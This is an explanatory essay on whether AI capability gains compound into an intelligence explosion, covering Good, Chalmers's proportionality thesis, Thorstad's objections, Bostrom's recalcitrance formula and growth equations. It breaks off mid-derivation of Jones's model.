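# Does intelligence compound? Smooth and sudden gains in AI capability, and whether smarter systems improve AI faster

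## The two questions and the terms needed to discuss them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until machines far exceed human ability. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and most use the term whether or not people still take part in the work.

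Good's argument raises two questions that can have separate answers. The first is whether capability rises smoothly. A system's capability landscape is the relation between its design and resources and what it can do. The landscape is smooth where small changes in design or resources bring small changes in ability. A discontinuity is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts, and researchers usually express its size in years of past progress. The second question is whether gains compound. Progress accelerates if each gain in intelligence raises the ability to make further gains by as much or more, and slows if the increase is smaller. Good argued that gains compound, but his argument leaves open whether the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive suddenly or after a long series of machines that were almost as capable.

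### Four combinations

Progress can be smooth and compounding, like money in a savings account. Each interest payment is small, but it adds to the sum that earns the next one. In AI, this would look like a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building its successor, followed by assistants that do 2%, 5% and eventually 50%. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander's essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes such a progression. Progress can also be smooth and slowing. A runner in training may take many minutes off a marathon time in the first year and only seconds in the fifth, with no sudden change along the way.

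Jumps can occur with or without feedback. A chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium below the critical size. With slightly more uranium, each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average, and the reaction feeds itself. This case is jumpy and compounding. Replacing a ferry with a bridge may cut the crossing time overnight from half an hour to two minutes, far more than years of better ferries had achieved. But the bridge does not help anyone build a faster bridge, and later savings are small, so this case is jumpy and slowing. A new training method would also be jumpy and slowing if it raised a model's scores all at once and then produced few further gains.

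So progress can be fast without a jump, and a jump can happen without a feedback loop. Alexander compares gradual but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

The field's vocabulary often blurs the distinction. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) contrasts a "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a "slow takeoff", a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the real thing. The name "slow" is misleading because, as Alexander points out, the "slow" curve lies above the "fast" one at every date, since weaker AI systems have been speeding up research all along. "Discontinuity" also has a second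 use. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Such a discontinuity could follow from a smooth rise in capability.

### Kinds of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity grows by the same amount at each step, and exponential when it grows by the same percentage. It is faster than exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an example of slowing growth, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The figures below show each kind of growth starting from 100.

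| Kind of growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | 100 | 110 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 121 |
| Linear (10 points each step) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Exponential (10% each step) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Faster than exponential (10%, 20%, 30%, ...) | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 |

All four series are at 110 after one step, and linear and exponential growth are still hard to tell apart after three. With noisy data, telling them apart takes more steps. The slowing series never passes 122.

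The difference also shows in doubling times, which stay fixed in exponential growth and shrink in faster-than-exponential growth. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the formula reaches infinity at that date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this of a real system; something would stop the process first. Not all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. The series with gains of 10%, 20% and 30% becomes enormous if it continues, but it stays finite at every step. Any of these kinds of growth can also hit a ceiling, in which case what looked exponential was the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

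Different causes can produce the same growth curve, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause. Exponential progress may come from feedback, in which each improvement helps produce the next, or from a research budget that happens to grow by a fixed percentage every year.

### How developers build a model

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are very long calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train such a network in two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text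 it has not seen, so lower is better. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

The result depends on three inputs. Computing power, counted in arithmetic operations, limits how large the network can be and how much text or how many attempts it can learn from. Data determine what there is to learn, and Ord notes that they are scarce in many domains, especially where knowledge is hard to put into words. Algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the training procedure, determine how much the model learns from each operation and each piece of data.

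Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It doubles when the computing power needed halves. Forecasters often adjust the raw amount of computing power for better software and call the result "effective compute". If efficiency doubles, a training run that uses the same amount of computing power counts as twice as large. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as computing power, data or model size grows.

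AI can help with each ingredient, but at very different speeds. The generation time is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from a system to the improved successor it helps build. In Ord's examples, this is seconds for rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, months for developing a better pretraining method, and decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed.

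### Why the measure matters

Whether growth counts as linear, exponential or faster depends on the scale, and intelligence lacks the natural units that length and weight have. Ord separates two difficulties. First, people disagree about what intelligence is, for example whether it consists in having many abilities or in learning new ones efficiently. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine how far apart they are, so someone would still have to assign the numbers.

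Ord's example is chess. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which rating bodies calculate from the results of games. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula for the odds in the stronger player's favour is

odds = 10^(D/400)

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1.

Chess programs have improved at a fairly even pace in Elo points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) tracks the top-rated program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. Its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. The odds in its favor start at 1 to 1 and multiply by ten every eight years, reaching 10 to 1, then 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Over the same period, the share of points it can expect to take from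 that opponent rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%, so on this scale its gains shrink. All three scales describe the same games. Ord finds it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" better describes progress in chess, and there may be no fact that settles it.

Claims about jumps depend on the scale too. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for discontinuities in many technologies, assumed a linear trend in Elo and found no jump in chess equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The only jump it considered notable came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress. Part of that gain came from faster computers, which the Swedish testers introduced at about the same time as a strong new program. An analyst who assumed a linear trend in odds would see a huge discontinuity in the simplified example, where the odds rise by 99 over the first sixteen years and by 900 over the next eight.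 Scoring rules can also create apparent jumps, for instance by giving credit only for a perfect answer.

The choice of scale also decides the shape of gains in reliability. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000. If the system became perfect, the success rate would stop at 100%, but the number of tasks between failures would be infinite. Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of any length of the kind in the test. It could still lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as learning quickly from few examples.

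The same difficulty affects the philosophical case for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers defends a version of Good's argument in which each AI system exceeds its creator by at least a fixed margin. He concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. For example, scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130 rise by equal steps, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count as equal steps, the steps shrink because the gains fall from 10% to 9% to 8%. Chalmers therefore allows only measures that fit reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. This rules out perverse scales, but it probably doesn't settle whether to use Elo points or odds.

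Some facts about capability don't depend on the scale used to measure it. If one system outranks another in Elo, it also does so in odds, and the date on which a program first beat a given opponent is the same on both scales. Ord adds a mathematical example. If neither of two measures can grow without limit unless the other does, then growth that reaches infinity by a certain date on one also reaches it by that date on the other. Researchers can also measure something that has natural units, and they often choose algorithmic efficiency because everyone can count operations in the same way. But Ord observes that a model of rising efficiency describes more and cheaper AI labour and leaves out any rise in the intelligence of each worker.

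### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical arguments and growth equations can establish what would have to be true for gains to compound, but they cannot supply the numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop from capability to research and back to capability. Suppose that 1% more capability raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output raises capability by 1.5%. The product is 0.75, so a 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.75%, and each round is weaker than the one before. If the first elasticity were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the product would be 1.2 and each round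 would be stronger.

The most direct evidence about smoothness comes from training experiments, because researchers can vary the computing power or the data and hold the rest fixed. These experiments provide little evidence about compounding, since the models in them usually do none of the research. Evolution and the history of technology provide evidence on both questions because they contain many completed cases. Researchers can count how often large jumps occurred and see whether growth sped up over long periods, but each case resembles AI only in part.

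Trends at the frontier show how fast and how steadily the best systems improve, but they are weaker evidence about whether gains compound than they may seem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. To tell whether progress is self-amplifying, one has to look at how much AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over into the next system, how long each cycle of improvement takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

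Researchers measure parts of the loop in several ways. One measure is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Another is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input, such as AI labour, can replace another, such as computing power for experiments. When this elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. Both measures are estimated from a limited range of past data. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, because returns beyond that range may differ. In Ord's view, an elasticity above 1 between capability and its rate of growth is limited evidence for an explosion.

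Studies of whether a gain in one ability carries over to others matter because the loop could run on a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI systems that get better at optimising benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work. Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems let researchers observe a loop directly, though often only a small part of the full one. If a model keeps rewriting the software around it but is not itself changed, it will probably run out of improvements soon. AI companies' own records cover the real research process, and can show how much of the work AI now does and how much time it saves. But the companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and saving a lot of time on one task may speed up the whole process very little if a slower task limits its pace.

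## The philosophical argument that intelligence gains compound

Good stated his argument in a few sentences. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt it as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can point to the premise that fails. In this chain, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

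1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of his argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest.

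### Reaching human level and passing it

Two arguments support premise 1. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and any beings who ask how likely that was will live where the luck occurred.

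Premise 2 relies on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Neither is copying a brain, because a more accurate copy would not be smarter. Machine learning seems to qualify, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent of premise 2 could argue that human intelligence happens to lie at a peak, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

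Premises 1 and 2 don't involve compounding, and a single small step past human level is enough to satisfy premise 2. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that premise 3 requires.

### Where the proportionality thesis enters

To defend premise 3, Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is the work of AIₙ and exceeds it by at least δ. The defence then has three steps:

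- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- Each AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- If the sequence goes on long enough, it reaches AI++.

The first step is true by definition. The third could fail if δ is a fixed number of points, because gains of that size might never add up to superintelligence. Chalmers avoids this problem by treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

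The second step makes the substantive claim that if one system is significantly more intelligent than another, it must be able to create something significantly more intelligent than anything the other can create. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI₁ that is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best system AI₁ can design is at least 10% better than the best system people can design, which is at least as good as AI₁, since people built AI₁. So AI₁ can build an AI₂ at 121% of the human level, AI₂ can build an AI₃ at 133%, and so on.

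Good's original reasoning supports less than this, because a better designer can design something better, but the improvement may be smaller each time. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the commentators, objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions already exclude such a series, because each system must exceed its creator by at least δ. This reply defends the logic but leaves open whether real systems would satisfy the definition. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

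How far intelligence rises depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, whereas Chalmers's series of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never gains more than about 21% in total. The table adds some cases in between. In every case, the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before.

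| Each gain as a share of the previous gain | Limit, as a multiple of the starting level | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 49 |
| 99% | About 17,000 | 65 |
| 95% | About 7 | Never reached |
| 90% | About 2.7 | Never reached |
| 50% | About 1.2 | Never reached |

So the conclusion can be true even if the thesis, strictly read, is false. Gains that shrink by 1% per generation violate the thesis but still add up to more than a hundredfold increase. The gains must shrink slowly, though, since those that shrink by 5% per generation level off at about seven times the starting level. Chalmers also allows for a restricted thesis that has to hold only for one type of system, one value of δ and a limited number of generations, perhaps 100.

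None of this determines how long the process takes. Forty-nine generations take 49 years at one a year and about four years at one a month. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. In the extreme version, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor and twice as fast, so growth would reach infinity at a finite date, though Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is possible only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The extreme version assumes this by doubling the speed each generation, but in practice every part of the cycle would have to speed up, including any manufacturing.

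### A version without "intelligence"

Some critics deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, or that it makes sense to compare people and machines on it. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any capacity G that researchers can compare between systems, such as programming ability. Let G(a) be the amount of G that system a has, and let G′(a) be the largest amount of G in any system that a is able to create. Then G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves, and for any two systems a and b in the line of descent that follows,

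if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

The second condition is a formal version of the proportionality thesis. It requires, for example, that a system with 10% more G be able to create systems with at least 10% more G.

The explosion follows by induction. Let AI₀ be humanity and let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. The second condition implies that G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀). Because people could build AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). So AI₁ can build an AI₂ whose G is at least δ times its own, and the same step applies to every successor. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

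An explosion in programming ability (G) would matter mainly if it raised other abilities too. Chalmers requires only a loose connection, in which a high enough G leads to any given level of another ability, H. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, a loop that raises G by 10% per generation needs 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would need if H rose in proportion to G. Chalmers acknowledges that how closely different abilities rise together is an open question.

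This version answers the objection from critics who reject the concept of general intelligence. But proportionality is no easier to establish, because G must still be measured on a scale where "10% more" is meaningful.

### The structural obstacles

Chalmers calls the ways a capacity might fail to amplify itself "structural obstacles". One is a limit on intelligence at or near the human level. Physics and the theory of computation may well impose limits, but Chalmers sees little reason to place them there, and it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to the maximum. The 2012 reply added that the space of possible computations is vast. That makes a limit just above the human level unlikely, but the argument also requires that the higher levels be reachable.

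Human intelligence might also lie below the point at which takeoff can start. More intelligent systems would then be possible, but people could not build one. Chalmers replies, using the arguments for premises 1 and 2, that if people can build a human-level system by an extendible method, they can build a slightly better one.

A third possibility is that improvement gets stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this less likely because a design can vary in an enormous number of dimensions, which gives many possible ways to improve it. But a large number of dimensions doesn't by itself prevent a system from getting stuck early. Suppose a design has 1,000 features, each of which can be changed in one way, and the quality of every resulting design is an independent random number. Only one design in 1,001 is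 then better than all its neighbours. But an average design starts with about 500 better neighbours, and moving to one of these at random halves the expected number of better neighbours at the next step, so the climb typically ends within ten steps. Having many dimensions helps much more if the capability landscape is smooth, meaning that similar designs have similar abilities, but philosophical argument can't establish that it is.

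Chalmers also points out that designers can go beyond hill-climbing by "hill-leaping", which means seeing a promising region some distance away and going straight to it. He used this point again in 2012 to answer McDermott's objection that no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that no single method needs to be, because more intelligent systems will probably invent new ones. This is a good reply to the worry about local peaks, but it leaves open how much harder each new leap is to find than the last.

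### The Turing example

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next generation that is more than 10% better. His example is Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. Chalmers suggests that Turing's design capacity was only a relatively small amount greater than an average human's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing of importance.

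Thorstad raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Returns may be high at the start of a field and fall later. Second, the example switches between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they were much less able to design computers. Using "design capacity" throughout does not help, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

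Both objections succeed, and the word "small" is also a problem, because the proportionality thesis compares two ratios and the example provides neither. If the evidence for Turing's design capacity is what he designed, then the gap between him and an average person was large, as Thorstad also remarks. If the evidence is something like an intelligence test score, the gap may have been small, but then the example needs an equally independent measure of the machines. The example makes it plausible that a modest advantage in talent can sometimes have very large results, but it cannot show that this would happen 49 times in a row.

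Chalmers reports a parody that shows the same gap. A teacher at a talk in Berkeley proposed defining a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers thinks proportionality probably fails for teaching: a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI design may differ, since designers can change a system's architecture, while a teacher can't redesign a pupil's brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish Good's conclusion.

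Chalmers has a fallback argument in case intelligence levels off. He describes a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which makes it about 158 million times faster than the whole project. He thinks the gap between this being and us would be at least as great as the gap between a human and a dog. This is plausible as a claim about consequences, but it does not support the proportionality thesis, because the 2010 argument explicitly excludes pure increases in speed from counting as increases in intelligence.

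### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* approaches the same question through rates of change. As Thorstad sets it out, the formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, so whether gains compound depends on how the two quantities change as the system improves.

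If the system does the design work itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of change is then proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic, so intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's worked example, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, but the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start by month 17.9, and the curve reaches infinity at month 18. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two changes cancel and growth is linear.

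Bostrom therefore needs reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad goes through the five in the book. Three are ordinary improvements: refining the first brain emulation, giving a system more to read (such as the whole Library of Congress), and running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, or for long enough, to produce an explosion. The other two are that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, and that a system might become general enough to reason about how to improve itself. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. That is a fair criticism of the evidence in the book, though the last reason describes a mechanism that researchers can now test.

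### Harder problems and more researchers

Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast enough. The first is that the burden of proof is high, because it is an extraordinary claim that machines will go as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A short period of rapid growth is not enough evidence, since many quantities grow fast and then level off, including world population, which a 1960 model projected would reach infinity in 2026. This is a reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't settle the question alone, because how low depends partly on how often growth has accelerated in the past.

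The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. Even a better angler faces this problem, because fewer easy fish are left. AI systems doing research might avoid some human difficulties, such as the years it takes to learn a large field, but they would still find the easy discoveries first. Even a small decline in returns would become large over many cycles of improvement.

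Progress can accelerate even as each step gets harder, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and each further doubling takes three times as much effort as the one before. If every doubling of capability also quadruples monthly research effort, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. If it only doubles monthly effort, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Returns to effort diminish equally fast in both cases. In Bostrom's terms, rising recalcitrance slows progress only if optimisation power grows more slowly than recalcitrance.

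Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already account for diminishing returns in their models. He uses diminishing returns to argue that the explosion claim needs stronger evidence, not to prove that progress must slow. To tell whether intelligence gains compound, researchers have to estimate how fast difficulty and effort rise, because neither the general fact that ideas get harder to find nor the possibility of acceleration settles the question.

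Effort could rise quickly because better AI systems may also be cheaper to run, which would let developers run more of them. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the possibility of strong growth with a mathematical model that by default makes the number of AI researchers proportional to effective compute. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that two copies of one system lack the different ideas and training that two human researchers bring. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A laboratory that hired more people instead would have to draw on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits would on average be less able than Ava. The critic accepted that a few copies might raise output roughly in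 proportion, but expected a company staffed only by Avas to share every blind spot.

The critic is probably right about large numbers of identical copies working on one problem. Copies that work on separate problems or have different training would lose less. Strict proportionality is therefore an optimistic assumption, but research effort could still grow a great deal.

Thorstad's third reason is that one slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power would all be hard to speed up a thousandfold. This counts strongly against an intelligence explosion that depends on new hardware and happens within days. For a loop that changes only software, the argument's strength depends on how far researchers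 can work around whatever is scarce.

The fourth reason is physical. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same area produces more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist and denies only that human intelligence is close to them. Both positions can be true, because resource shortages could slow growth well below those limits. Chalmers lists shortages among the possible defeaters, although he acknowledges in a footnote that a system without the resources could also be said never to have had the capacity. Counting shortages as defeaters makes his conclusion weaker than it first appears, because a process that stopped after three generations for lack of energy would not contradict "absent defeaters, there will be AI++".

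### Hardware growth and performance

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power used rose exponentially over time, while performance rose only linearly. If that pattern holds for intelligence in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

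Part of the pattern comes from the choice of scale, since a straight line in Elo points is an exponential in odds. It is less obvious how to rescale measures of weather forecasting. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that does show consistent exponential growth, and points out that the rest of the argument would then have to hold under the same measure. Transistor counts, for example, rose from 3,500 on the best chips of 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. But the proportionality thesis looks false under that measure, because a computer of 2022 was not 33 million times better at designing computers.

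But the findings of Thompson and colleagues cover only part of the loop. They relate computing power to performance, and compounding also depends on how much extra research a gain in performance makes possible. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds one point to a system's score. If each extra point doubles the amount of research the system gets done, research output rises in proportion to computing power. If each extra point adds only a fixed amount of research, output rises very slowly. Performance follows the same linear trend in both cases. Computing power can also increase the number of workers without changing their ability. Kirk-Giannini makes this point in the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, in reply to the critic's observation that models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. Duplicating an AI researcher adds someone to work on other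 tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong measure of the benefit.

The dispute over Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, also depends on the choice of measure. Bostrom imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant design effort, roughly in line with past hardware and software trends. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law grew. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace of doubling only by spending far more on research. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

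Bostrom, however, defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, while productivity here concerns the effort needed per doubling. Capacity that doubles every two years rises about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort rises eighteenfold over the same period, the effort per unit of capacity still falls by a factor of about 165,000. So after correcting for effort alone, recalcitrance still falls sharply, at least for hardware. Thorstad's case depends on the other correction, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. If every doubling of capacity adds one equal step of intelligence, then recalcitrance is the effort per step, and it rises eighteenfold. Whether recalcitrance rose or fell over this period therefore depends on whether a unit of improvement is a fixed amount of capacity or a doubling of it.

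### A shorter explosion

The claim that proportionality always holds has little support. A single example from the 1930s or 1940s can't establish it, and Bostrom's historical argument depends on a contestable measure. The rest of Chalmers's argument is stronger. The induction is valid, a step beyond human level doesn't require compounding, and the version with G avoids the dispute over what intelligence is. The argument still needs evidence that gains shrink slowly enough, over enough generations.

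The number of generations needed depends on the size of the explosion. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, a tenfold rise 25 and a doubling only eight. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and directs the objection at claims of growth over many orders of magnitude. Recent defenders have moved towards a more modest claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a weak hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is much better supported and nearly as worrying.

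Even a smaller explosion requires returns that fall slowly. With a first gain of 10%, capability never doubles if each gain is half the one before. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, capability doubles after 12 generations and then levels off at less than three times its starting level.

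## The equations that separate accelerating from slowing progress

Chalmers's argument counts generations. A growth equation adds time, by relating the speed of progress to the level that technology has already reached. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast. If p is 1, it makes progress twice as fast, and if p is 0, it makes no difference. Bostrom's cases of hyperbolic, exponential and linear growth correspond to these three values.

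A technology that has doubled must gain twice as much to double again. If it is also improving twice as fast, the second doubling takes as long as the first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| p | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) | Kind of growth | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
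| 0 | 24 | 48 | Linear | Never |
| 0.5 | 17 | 24 | Quadratic | Never |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Exponential | Never |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | Hyperbolic | After 41 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Hyperbolic | After 24 months |

When p is below 1, technology improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The graph climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

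Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge. Human reactions could conceivably keep progress exponential. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares this to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and dropped them as infections fell. People might likewise put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow.

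### Jones's equation applied to AI

To find out what determines p, researchers on AI have borrowed from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a class of models in which a larger research effort brings faster growth, a prediction that did not fit the record of industrialised countries. In the notation now usual, the repaired equation is

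dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of people working at the same time raises the speed of progress by only 52%, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p equals 1 − β, so any positive β makes progress slow down. Steady exponential growth then requires more and more researchers, which is why the long-run growth rate in Jones's model depends on population growth.

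Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected it to exceed 1 for one very large machine. Human scientists communicate mainly in words, but the parts of a machine could share everything they contain, so a machine with n times the capacity might do much more than n times the science.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then

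L = CA

where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers and A is their algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

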